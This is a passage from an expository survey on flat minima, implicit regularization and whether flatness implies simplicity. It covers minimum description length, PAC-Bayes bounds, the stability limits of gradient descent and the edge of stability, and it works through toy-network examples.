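# Flat minima, implicit regularization and whether flatness amounts to simplicity

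## What do flatness, implicit regularization and simplicity mean?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters at which the training error is low and stays low when the parameters change slightly. Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to reach certain solutions that fit the data rather than others, even though nothing in its objective favors them. Both ideas come from the study of why large neural networks predict well on new data. Researchers often link them to a third idea, that these solutions are simple. But "simple" has several meanings in this literature, and it is not obvious that they coincide.

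### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network computes a function from inputs (such as the pixels of an image) to outputs (such as a label for the image). Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples, often as a sum of squared errors.

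Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(w), the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters w, and moves in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the full gradient takes a pass over the whole data set, so most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Smaller batches give noisier estimates. Theorists also study gradient flow, the limit in which the step size shrinks to zero and the steps merge into a smooth path.

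A network with two parameters can show much of this. If it multiplies its input by b and then by a, it computes f(x) = abx. If its only training example is the input 1 with a nonzero target c, the loss is (ab − c)², and its derivatives are 2b(ab − c) with respect to a and 2a(ab − c) with respect to b. With c = 1, a starting point of a = 2 and b = 1, and a step size of 0.1, the gradient is (2, 4), so one step leads to a = 1.8 and b = 0.6. The product drops from 2 to 1.08, and the loss from 1 to 0.0064. Further steps bring the product to 1, but the loss depends only on the product, so (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all give zero loss. In general, the zero-loss points form the hyperbola ab = c. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, and Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient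 Flow Solutions*, analysed chains of this kind with any number of layers. These networks are useful because one can work out the answers by hand and still see some of the odd behaviour of real training.

A parameter setting that fits every training example exactly is an interpolating solution. Large networks have a great many of them because, as in the toy network, each example imposes one equation and there are more unknowns than equations. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, made this precise for smooth networks with a single numerical output. If such a network has n parameters and d training examples, with n larger than d, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. In the toy network n − d is 2 − 1, which gives a curve. At c = 0 the set is two crossing lines,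 but any change to c, however small, makes it a smooth curve again.

The toy network is unusual in that every point on its curve computes the same function. In general, as *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out, interpolating solutions that agree on all the training data may still give different predictions on new inputs.

### Why fitting the data explains so little

A well-known experiment drew attention to the question of which of these solutions training finds. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes with 50,000 for training, after replacing the labels with random ones. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level.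 With the true labels and the same training setup, it also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 2n + d is 102,352. The smallest network they trained had about 1.2 million weights.

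Classical learning theory ties good prediction to limited capacity. If a class of functions is too limited to fit noise, then a good fit to the training data is probably not an accident. This account fails for networks that can fit random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, add that counting only the functions that training can reach does not help, because training reached the random-label solutions too. Explicit regularizers, the penalties and other techniques that engineers add to discourage overfitting, also explain little. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they helped, but they do not explain why the network learned rather than memorized.

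Not everyone found this mysterious. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the effect with a polynomial of order 150 whose penalty grows with the order of the term: it fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise. He argues that older theory covers such cases, since what matters is which functions a learner favours and not how many it could represent. One of the bounds he uses runs as follows. Fix, before looking at the data, a code that describes each function in some number of bits K. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

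error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The small Inception network, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the square-root term is about 19, which is too large to be useful because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the same function could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the term would fall to about 0.26.

Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that this theorem connects the simplicity of a single function to prediction, as it seems to. Such a bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, and they argue that this is an assumption about the learning problem that the bound does not supply. The random labels partly support their argument. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes carry about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all cannot have a description much shorter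 than that, even given the images. The network trained on true labels may have a far shorter one. The bound is valid in both cases, but it does not explain why training on real images should end at a compressible function when incompressible ones fit equally well.

### Implicit regularization

The missing preference may come from the training procedure. (It may also come from the architecture. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines the proposal that solutions which predict well take up most of the zero-loss region.) Linear regression shows how training can favor one solution. Suppose the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it, and so do (5, 0), but on the new input (1, 0) the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the training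 input to the weights, so gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 2), and it stops at the weights (1, 2). Of all the weights that fit the example, these have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for SGD on any linear model with at least as many features as examples.

That procedure includes no penalty on the norm. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, define an implicit bias as a preference among minima that the loss function does not encode. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, treat "implicit bias" and "implicit regularization" as synonyms. They look for an equivalent penalty, a term R such that explicitly minimizing the loss plus R gives the same result as running the procedure on the loss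 alone. They note that rigorous derivations of this kind mostly concern shallow or linear networks, matrix factorization and full-batch training, which differ from what practitioners do. Sterkenburg and colleagues would reserve "regularization" for methods that give up some fit in exchange for simplicity, and call a preference among perfect fits an implicit inductive bias. The distinction is a good one, but "implicit regularization" is still commonly used for such preferences.

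A small norm does not guarantee good predictions either. On the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found a minimum-norm solution with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error halved.

### Measuring flatness

To say how flat a minimum is, one needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a small disturbance ε of the parameters,

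L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·ε + ½ εᵀHε.

At a minimum the gradient vanishes and the last term decides how fast the loss rises. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and sharpness condenses these eigenvalues into a single number. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) lists the usual choices:

- The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the steepest direction.
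- The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues.
- The worst rise in loss within a ball is the most that the loss can increase when the parameters move by at most some radius ρ.

These measures of flatness are closely related. At a minimum, the second-order expansion gives a worst rise in loss of about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) uses the same expansion to connect the worst rise to λ. The average rise over random directions is about ρ² times the trace, divided by twice the number of parameters. But the largest eigenvalue and the trace can give different answers about which minimum is flattest. Wen and colleagues constructed a four-parameter loss with two nonzero eigenvalues that vary along the zero-loss surface, and the larger eigenvalue is smallest at a different point from their sum, which is the trace. The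 trace also grows with the number of parameters, which makes it awkward for comparing networks of different sizes, as *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) points out.

In the toy network, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue equals its trace because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. On the curve ab = c, the second derivatives are 2b² for a, 2a² for b and 2ab for the mixed term, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change, and the other corresponds to the direction perpendicular to it. A companion to Cooper's theorem covers the general case, in which the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros.

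Under this formula, some solutions are much sharper than others. With c = 1, the point (1, 1) has sharpness 4 and the point (10, 0.1) has sharpness 200.02. Moving the parameters a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss to about 0.02 from the first point and to about 1 from the second. The flattest solutions have a and b of equal size, with sharpness 4|c|. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the flattest solutions of longer chains are also balanced, with all layers equally large.

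Yet (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, f(x) = x, and this freedom to rescale the layers underlies a serious objection to using flatness to measure anything. In linear regression, by contrast, different functions can have the same sharpness. The Hessian of the squared error does not depend on the weights, so in the two-weight example above, (1, 2) and (5, 0) both have sharpness 10, although they make different predictions.

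### Seven meanings of "simple"

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, observe that work on flatness and work on simplicity often have different objects in view. Flatness concerns the loss around a point in parameter space. "Simplicity bias" usually concerns the features that a network uses. The literature contains at least these senses of the word:

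- Short program: the shortest program that outputs the function has few bits. This length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general, though any actual program gives an upper limit.
- Few bits of weights: a short message in an agreed code is enough to state the parameters.
- Large parameter volume: a large share of parameter space, under a stated prior, computes nearly the same function.
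- Small norm or large margin: the weights are small, or the training examples lie far on the correct side of the decision boundary relative to the size of the weights.
- Low rank: the matrices of weights or of learned features have few independent directions.
- Smoothness in the input: the output changes slowly as the input changes.
- Reliance on easy features: the network predicts from features that are easy to learn, such as linear ones, when harder ones would fit as well.

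Short programs, smoothness and easy features are properties of the function, whereas the norm and the number of bits are properties of the parameters. Two parameter settings can therefore compute the same function but differ in either of these. Several senses of simplicity also depend on a choice of language, since a function that is short in one code can be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat a standard warning against counting parameters: the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which a suitable α produces any given pattern of signs.

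In the toy network, low sharpness implies simplicity in one of the seven senses, a small weight norm, because the sharpness 2(a² + b²) is exactly twice the squared norm of the weights. The flattest solution is therefore the one with the smallest norm. But every solution on the curve computes the same function, so this example can't show whether flatter solutions compute simpler functions. In linear regression, the solutions compute different functions but all have the same sharpness. A more general argument, based on description length, is roughly that the weights at a flat minimum can be stated less precisely and so in fewer bits, but this too is about the weights, not the function. The harder case is a nonlinear network whose interpolating solutions differ in both their sharpness and the functions they compute.

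## Why would a flat minimum be a simple solution?

The argument linking flatness to simplicity is that the weights at a flat minimum can be stated in fewer digits than those at a sharp minimum, where a small error in a weight spoils the fit. This matters under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which is to choose the model that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe its errors on the data.

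### The cost of stating a weight

The idea entered neural network research with Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They imagine a sender and a receiver who have agreed on a network architecture. Both can see the training inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its error on each example. The receiver runs the network and uses the errors to recover the correct outputs exactly. Hinton and van Camp expect a network to predict well on new data when its weights contain much less information than the outputs it was trained on.

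To encode a weight, the two parties need an agreed probability distribution over its possible values. A value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For a rounded number, p is roughly the height of the probability density at that value times the width of the rounding interval. If the width is fixed and the density is a Gaussian centred on zero, the number of bits grows with the square of the weight, and minimizing the length of the whole message amounts to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Hinton and van Camp considered a fixed width "a terrible waste of bits", because a network may work just as well when some of its weights are only roughly right.

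Flatness determines how wide the interval can be. Take a single weight at a minimum where the curvature is λ, and let ε be the largest acceptable rise in the loss. Moving the weight by Δ raises the loss by about ½λΔ², so Δ can be as large as √(2ε/λ). If the receiver knows only that the weight lies somewhere in a range of length R, the sender can divide the range into steps of length Δ and transmit the number of the right step. This takes about

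log₂(R / √(2ε/λ)) bits.

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, a weight with curvature 4 tolerates an error of 0.071 and costs 3.8 bits. A weight with curvature 200 tolerates an error of 0.01 and costs 6.6 bits. Each fourfold increase in curvature adds one bit. (As the toy network showed, curvatures of 4 and 200 can belong to the same function.)

With many weights, the bits needed for each one add up. If the weights affect the loss independently, the curvatures contribute ½ log₂ of their product to the total. This quantity differs from both of the usual measures of sharpness. A minimum with curvatures 1 and 100 has a trace of 101, and a minimum with curvatures 10 and 10 has a trace of 20, but both take the same number of bits to specify.

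### Boxes in weight space

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm on this argument. They presented it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997), which later authors usually cite. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays below a tolerable level. Such regions can have complicated shapes, so the algorithm looks for a box inside the region with edges parallel to the weight axes. If Δwᵢ is half the length of the edge for weight i, the number of bits needed to specify the box is, up to a constant, the sum of −log₂ Δwᵢ over all weights. The algorithm adds this sum to the training error as a penalty, so it explicitly favors flat minima, unlike ordinary gradient descent.

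Two conditions define the box. The first requires the network's outputs to change very little anywhere inside it. At an interpolating solution with squared error, the rise in training loss is the squared change in the outputs on the training inputs, so this condition agrees with flatness of the loss. Many boxes satisfy the first condition, and the second selects one of them by requiring every weight, when it moves by its own Δwᵢ, to change the outputs by the same amount. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, paraphrases this as requiring the minimum to be equally flat for each parameter. The curvatures need not be equal, because the box can be wide along insensitive weights and narrow along sensitive ones.

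For example, suppose two weights have curvatures of 4 and 200 and together may raise the loss by 0.01. If both have the same tolerance, 0.0099, stating the pair within a range of 1 takes 13.3 bits. If each is responsible for half of the rise, the tolerances are 0.05 and 0.0071, and stating the pair takes 11.5 bits. No other division of the rise gives a larger box. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add that with the first condition alone, their method would only reduce the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights, which other methods already did.

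In one of their experiments, networks were trained on 200 noisy examples to decide whether the first of two coordinates was positive. Because of the noise, the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten conventionally trained networks exceeded that rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained with the flatness penalty exceeded it by at most 0.25. The flat networks were also simple in an obvious sense, since they used one hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant second coordinate. But the weight from the first coordinate to that unit had reached 30 or −30, which is large enough to saturate the unit, so its output barely responds to small changes in the weight. In the toy network the flattest solution also had the smallest norm, but here a flat solution has a very large weight.

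Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain in *Nonlinear ICA through Low-Complexity Autoencoders* that the penalty also pushes the activations of hidden units towards zero, reduces their influence on the outputs, and discourages units from duplicating each other's influence. The resulting networks tend to describe each input with a few simple features. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warn that the method may be less useful when the true causes of the data can only be computed by complicated transformations.

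### Getting bits back

A box has hard edges, whereas the loss rises gradually. Hinton and van Camp instead describe the imprecision of a weight by a probability distribution Q, a Gaussian whose spread says how noisy the weight may be. The agreed distribution P, also a Gaussian, serves as the code. At first sight a noisy weight seems more expensive to send than a precise one, since the sender has to convey a spread as well as a value. The "bits back" argument shows that it is cheaper:

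1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw a precise weight w from Q, rounded to some very fine step t.
2. The sender transmits w in the code based on P, which takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, and then the errors that the network makes with this w.
3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same learning algorithm on them, and so arrives at the same Q.
4. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. There are −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them.

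Those random bits could have carried some other message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the cost. The step t then cancels, and the average net cost is

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights drawn from Q.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The earlier calculation is the special case where P is uniform on a range of length 1, Q is uniform on an interval of length 0.071 inside it, and t = 2⁻²⁰. The sender transmits 20 bits and the receiver gets 16.2 bits back, so the net message length is 3.8 bits. Honkela and Valpola (2004) report in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* that Wallace had already introduced this kind of coding in 1990.

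### PAC-Bayes bounds

So far nothing guarantees that a short message means good predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds supply such a guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), and they contain the same divergence. Fix a distribution P over weights before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every distribution Q satisfies

error of Q on new data ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))).

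Here the error of Q is the average error of networks drawn at random from Q. The KL term measures how much Q, which may depend on the data, differs from P, which is fixed in advance. It is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If Q is concentrated on one function, and that function has probability 2⁻ᴷ under P, the KL term is K ln 2, as in the compression bound that Wilson uses.

A flat minimum allows Q to be broad without raising the training error, and a broad Q can be closer to P. But breadth is only part of the KL term. Suppose that P is a Gaussian centred on w₀ with variance σ² in every direction, and Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w with variance sᵢ for weight i. Then

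KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ/σ² − 1 − ln(sᵢ/σ²)) + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The sum over the weights is zero when every sᵢ equals σ², which is possible if the minimum is flat enough. The last term, the squared distance from the prior's centre, does not depend on the curvature.

For this reason, flatness alone does not bound the error. With σ = 0.1, two minima can both be so flat that sᵢ = σ² leaves the training error at zero, yet lie at distances 1 and 10 from w₀. Their KL terms are then 50 and 5,000 nats. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is 0.17 for the nearer minimum and a useless 1.58 for the farther one. A wider prior doesn't necessarily help. With σ = 10, the distance term of the farther minimum falls to half a nat, but every weight that still needs a spread of 0.1 now adds about 4.1 nats, and a network may have millions of such weights.

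The weights' distance from the origin also appears in related results. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), the description length of a region of weights under a Gaussian prior depends on the region's volume and on its average distance from the origin, scaled by the prior's variances. Takeishi's bound for a variant of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that seeks flat minima, has a complexity term that grows with the squared norm of the weights.

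### From MNIST to language models

Such bounds were too loose to be informative about large networks until Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed tighter ones in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. Starting from the weights SGD had found, they adjusted the centre and spread of a Gaussian Q to make the bound as small as possible, in effect mapping the flat region around the solution. They centred the prior on the random initial weights because a prior centred on zero would have been farther from Q.

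The resulting bounds on the error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The actual test error of the randomized networks was 3.2% to 3.5%, so the bounds were loose, but they still showed that the networks did better than guessing. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension, a classical measure of a network's capacity, were between 26 million and 187 million, far too large to give a useful error bound with 55,000 examples.

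For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL term was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. That is far less than one bit per parameter or the 55,000 bits that a plain list of the labels would take. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of the same shape on random labels, the KL term was about 290,000 bits and the bound was vacuous. The code is therefore much shorter when the network learns than when it memorizes, but with only one distribution of weights per network, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to flatness and how much to distance. The guarantee covers the randomized network, not the single network that SGD produced, and Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD must end up in such regions.

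Bounds now exist for language models with billions of parameters, and the recent gains have come from better codes. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, report the tightest guarantees for models of this size. The previous best relied on quantization, which rounds each weight to about 4 bits. Their code uses about one bit per parameter for models trained with a compute-optimal balance of size and data. It gives better bounds than 4-bit quantization, even assuming that rounding does not make the model worse, and the bounds tighten as such models grow. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) instead improves the inequality itself, using a version with an adjustable parameter that one can optimize without penalty.

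Qiu and colleagues encode how a model's training data was selected, rather than the model's weights. A "student" model repeatedly generates candidate training data, and a "teacher" model, which has usually trained on real data, selects which samples the student trains on. The code records only these selections. The number of bits needed for each selection is roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's, so the code is short where the two distributions are already similar. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the list of selections can rerun the training and obtain the final model. The code's length is calculated without using the curvature of the loss.

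### From bits of weights to short programs

The inference from weights to function is sound in one direction, because a short code for the weights gives a short program for the function. The program can consist of the architecture, the prior P, a decoder and the coded weights. Its length is the number of bits for the weights plus a fixed overhead, and this is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the function. The program doesn't need bits-back coding, because the technique that Qiu and colleagues use for their selections can transmit a random draw from Q directly. With shared random numbers, this takes on average at most KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 5 bits, where KL is in bits. So if a network is flat and close to the centre of a simple prior, some network near it has a reasonably short program.

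Rounding the weights produces a nearby network in the flat region, not necessarily the one that training found. The tolerance ε limits only how much the training loss may rise, and two networks with nearly the same training loss may still disagree on new inputs. Scherlis and Belrose avoid part of this problem by defining the region as all networks whose output probabilities stay close to those of the original network over a set of inputs, whatever the correct answers are.

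A bigger difficulty is that the limit is only an upper limit on description length. A sharp minimum needs many digits in this particular code, but another code may describe it much more briefly. For example, the weights of a freshly initialized network look patternless and rounding them coarsely would change its outputs, yet a few lines of code and a random seed generate all of them. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. Such a network must be highly compressible, but its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and one can round them only so far.

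Codes for weights can therefore greatly overstate complexity. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its own initialization distribution is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, whereas storing the model's 31 million weights as 32-bit numbers takes about 1 billion. Their method tends to underestimate the size of the region of weights that give equivalent networks, so the true description length may be lower. Still, a shorter description in this code is weak evidence of a shorter program, because the code can produce a longer description than a plain list of the weights.

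The number of bits also depends on choices made before training. Hinton and van Camp give the example of a network with a few weights close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Encoding these weights takes fewer bits with a mixture of two narrow Gaussians than with a single Gaussian. They even let the data determine the prior, ignored the few bits needed to communicate it, and called it "a funny kind of prior". Hochreiter and Schmidhuber see an advantage in their method because it doesn't require choosing a good prior in advance. But their boxes depend on the coordinates used for the weights, and they assume that at least some of the weights in a good model need not be exact, which amounts to assuming that the problem has a flat solution.

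Recent work often makes this dependence explicit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the description length of the changes that further training makes to a pretrained language model. A short description means that the new model is simple given the old one, which may itself be very complex. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) assign shorter codes to functions that take up more of a given architecture's parameter space, and call them simpler according to the model's own bias. They also object that the classical theory behind Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument assumes that different parameters always give different functions, which is false for neural networks. Their own code replaces curvature with a measure of how degenerate the loss surface is.

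Trained networks may still be simple. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) shows that deep networks can compress their training data even after one counts the bits for the parameters. But a code for weights is not enough to conclude that the flatter of two solutions computes the simpler function. The networks in a flat region would also have to agree on new inputs, not only on the training data. And the architecture would have to give functions with short programs larger regions than functions without them, since otherwise a function at a sharp minimum could have the shorter program. Counting the bits at a single minimum can't show whether real architectures do this, because that depends on how they map parameters to functions.

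## How does gradient descent come to prefer flat minima?

Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and a step that works in a gentle valley overshoots in a steep one. This prevents it from settling in some sharp minima, even though it has no flatness penalty like Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's. Noise in the gradients rules out more sharp minima, and certain kinds of noise also push the parameters towards flatter solutions after they have fitted the data.

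### Sharp minima are unstable

Near a minimum, the loss along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ exceeds its minimum value by about ½λx², where x is the displacement from the minimum. The gradient is λx, so a step of size η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is between 0 and 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and x shrinks. If λ is above 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. Gradient descent can therefore stay near a minimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue there is at most 2/η.

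In the toy network f(x) = abx, the sharpness on the zero-loss curve is 2(a² + b²), so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable only where a² + b² ≤ 10. The solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) meet this condition. At (10, 0.1), which does not, each step multiplies a small error by about −19.

An iterate that starts beside an unstable minimum need not diverge. Write r = ab − c for the network's error. One step replaces a with a − 2ηrb and b with b − 2ηra, and multiplying out gives

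new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

Gradient flow leaves the imbalance a² − b² unchanged, but finite steps shrink it unless the error r is very large, and they shrink it fastest when the error is large. A smaller imbalance means a flatter solution on the curve. For example, with c = 1, gradient flow starting from (3.5, 0.3) would reach a minimum of sharpness 24.6. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 starts there with a loss of 0.0025, which climbs to 3.9 after eleven steps as the product ab swings back and forth across 1. The swings then die away, and the iterate settles at about (2.59, 0.39), where the sharpness is 13.8. Kreisler and colleagues prove that gradient descent has a similar flattening effect in longer chains.

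The run stops at a sharpness of 13.8, although solutions of sharpness 4 exist. Stability limits how sharp the minimum can be but does not select among the minima below that limit. The escape also depends on curvature that varies across the loss surface. In linear regression, where the curvature is constant, training with too large a step size diverges.

### Small batches lower the ceiling

With SGD, the curvature changes from batch to batch. Suppose that in a single direction it has mean λ and variance s². The expected squared error then grows or shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² + η²s² per step, and it stays bounded only if

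λ + s²/λ ≤ 2/η.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this condition. They call it mean-square stability, and it requires the expected squared distance from the minimum to stay bounded. In many dimensions, the covariance of the batch Hessians takes the place of s². Wu and co-authors used this kind of analysis in 2018 to study which minima SGD can select.

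The toy network shows the effect if it has two training examples, with inputs 0 and √2 and targets 0 and √2c. The average loss is still (ab − c)². With batches of one, half of the steps do nothing and the other half follow a loss with twice the average curvature, so the ceiling on the sharpness falls from 2/η to 1/η. At η = 0.1, a² + b² can now be at most 5.

The direction of the noise matters as well as its size. At an interpolating solution with one output and squared error, the Hessian of example i is Hᵢ = 2gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that example. The example can push the weights only along gᵢ, and the full Hessian H is the average of the Hᵢ. The noise therefore acts in the curved directions, where it does the most to destabilize the iterate, and leaves the flat ones alone. If every Hᵢ has the same trace T, then Hᵢ² = T·Hᵢ, and a step on one random example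 changes the expected squared distance ‖x‖² to

‖x‖² − η(2 − ηT) xᵀHx.

This is a decrease only if T < 2/η. Since T is also the trace of H, SGD with batches of one limits the trace to 2/η, whereas full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue, λ, to 2/η. If SGD draws B examples with replacement at each step, a sufficient condition for stability is tr(H)/B + (1 − 1/B)λ ≤ 2/η. A minimum with λ = 10 and a trace of 100 is stable for step sizes up to 0.2 at full batch, at least 0.105 with batches of ten, and only 0.02 with batches of one.

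Mean-square stability can be too strict a test. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SGD with η = 1 on two equally likely losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ². Each step multiplies θ by 0, which puts it at the minimum for good, or by −2, which quadruples θ². The expected value of θ² therefore doubles at every step, even though almost every run ends at the minimum.

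### The edge of stability

These conditions describe an iterate that is already near a minimum. Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually reaches the limit of the stable region before it gets there. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rises during training, a tendency known as progressive sharpening, until it reaches about 2/η. It then hovers there while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Cohen and co-authors called this regime the edge of stability.

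Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, on part of CIFAR10 with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The iterate then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing swings, and the loss rose. A quadratic model of the loss predicts the oscillation and the rise in loss, but it also predicts that the swings will grow for ever. In the actual run, the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the swings shrank.

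Damian and co-authors explained the drop in 2023 with the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let S be the largest Hessian eigenvalue, u its eigenvector, and x the displacement of the iterate from the middle of the valley w. Then

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The term xSu produces the oscillation. Because of the last term, a gradient step on the loss also takes a step of size ½ηx² down the gradient of the sharpness. This effect is negligible while x is small but grows with x², so larger swings reduce the sharpness faster. Damian and co-authors call this feedback self-stabilization. The shrinking imbalance in the toy network is an example, though the network's sharpness does not rise again afterwards because nothing in its loss drives the iterate back towards sharper solutions.

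When several eigenvalues reach 2/η together, their oscillations interact, often chaotically. Cohen and colleagues avoid having to track them by averaging over time. The average of x is zero, so the oscillation term drops out, but the average of x², written σ², is not. The averaged path then follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

They call this the central flow. To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Setting dS/dt to zero gives

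σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

whenever one eigenvalue is at the threshold and gradient flow would push it higher. Substituting this back removes from the loss gradient exactly the component that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is thus gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and with several eigenvalues at the threshold a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The derivation is informal, but its predictions are precise. On several architectures, the flow stayed close to the weights that gradient descent reached, and it predicted the variance of the oscillations along each unstable direction. It becomes less accurate at large step sizes, and errors accumulate more often with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) than with squared error. Damian and co-authors rigorously proved a narrower result, that under certain conditions gradient descent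 follows a path constrained to the stable region. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) has since derived the central flow from a function of two consecutive iterates. The same method also yields central flows for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam, the most common optimizer in practice.

At the edge of stability, the loss gradient pushes the iterate towards sharper regions and the oscillations counteract that push. Cohen and colleagues note that theory still does not explain why the sharpness rises at all. The central flow need not end at the flattest minimum. Both the gradient ∇L and σ² vanish at zero loss, so the flow stops at whichever minimum it has reached among those the step size permits. Halving the step size doubles the maximum sharpness that the minimum can have.

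### Label noise and the drift along the zero-loss set

Training can flatten a network that has fitted the data only if the parameters keep changing. With squared error, ordinary mini-batch noise vanishes at an interpolating solution because the gradient of every example is zero there. Label-noise SGD keeps the parameters changing by adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step.

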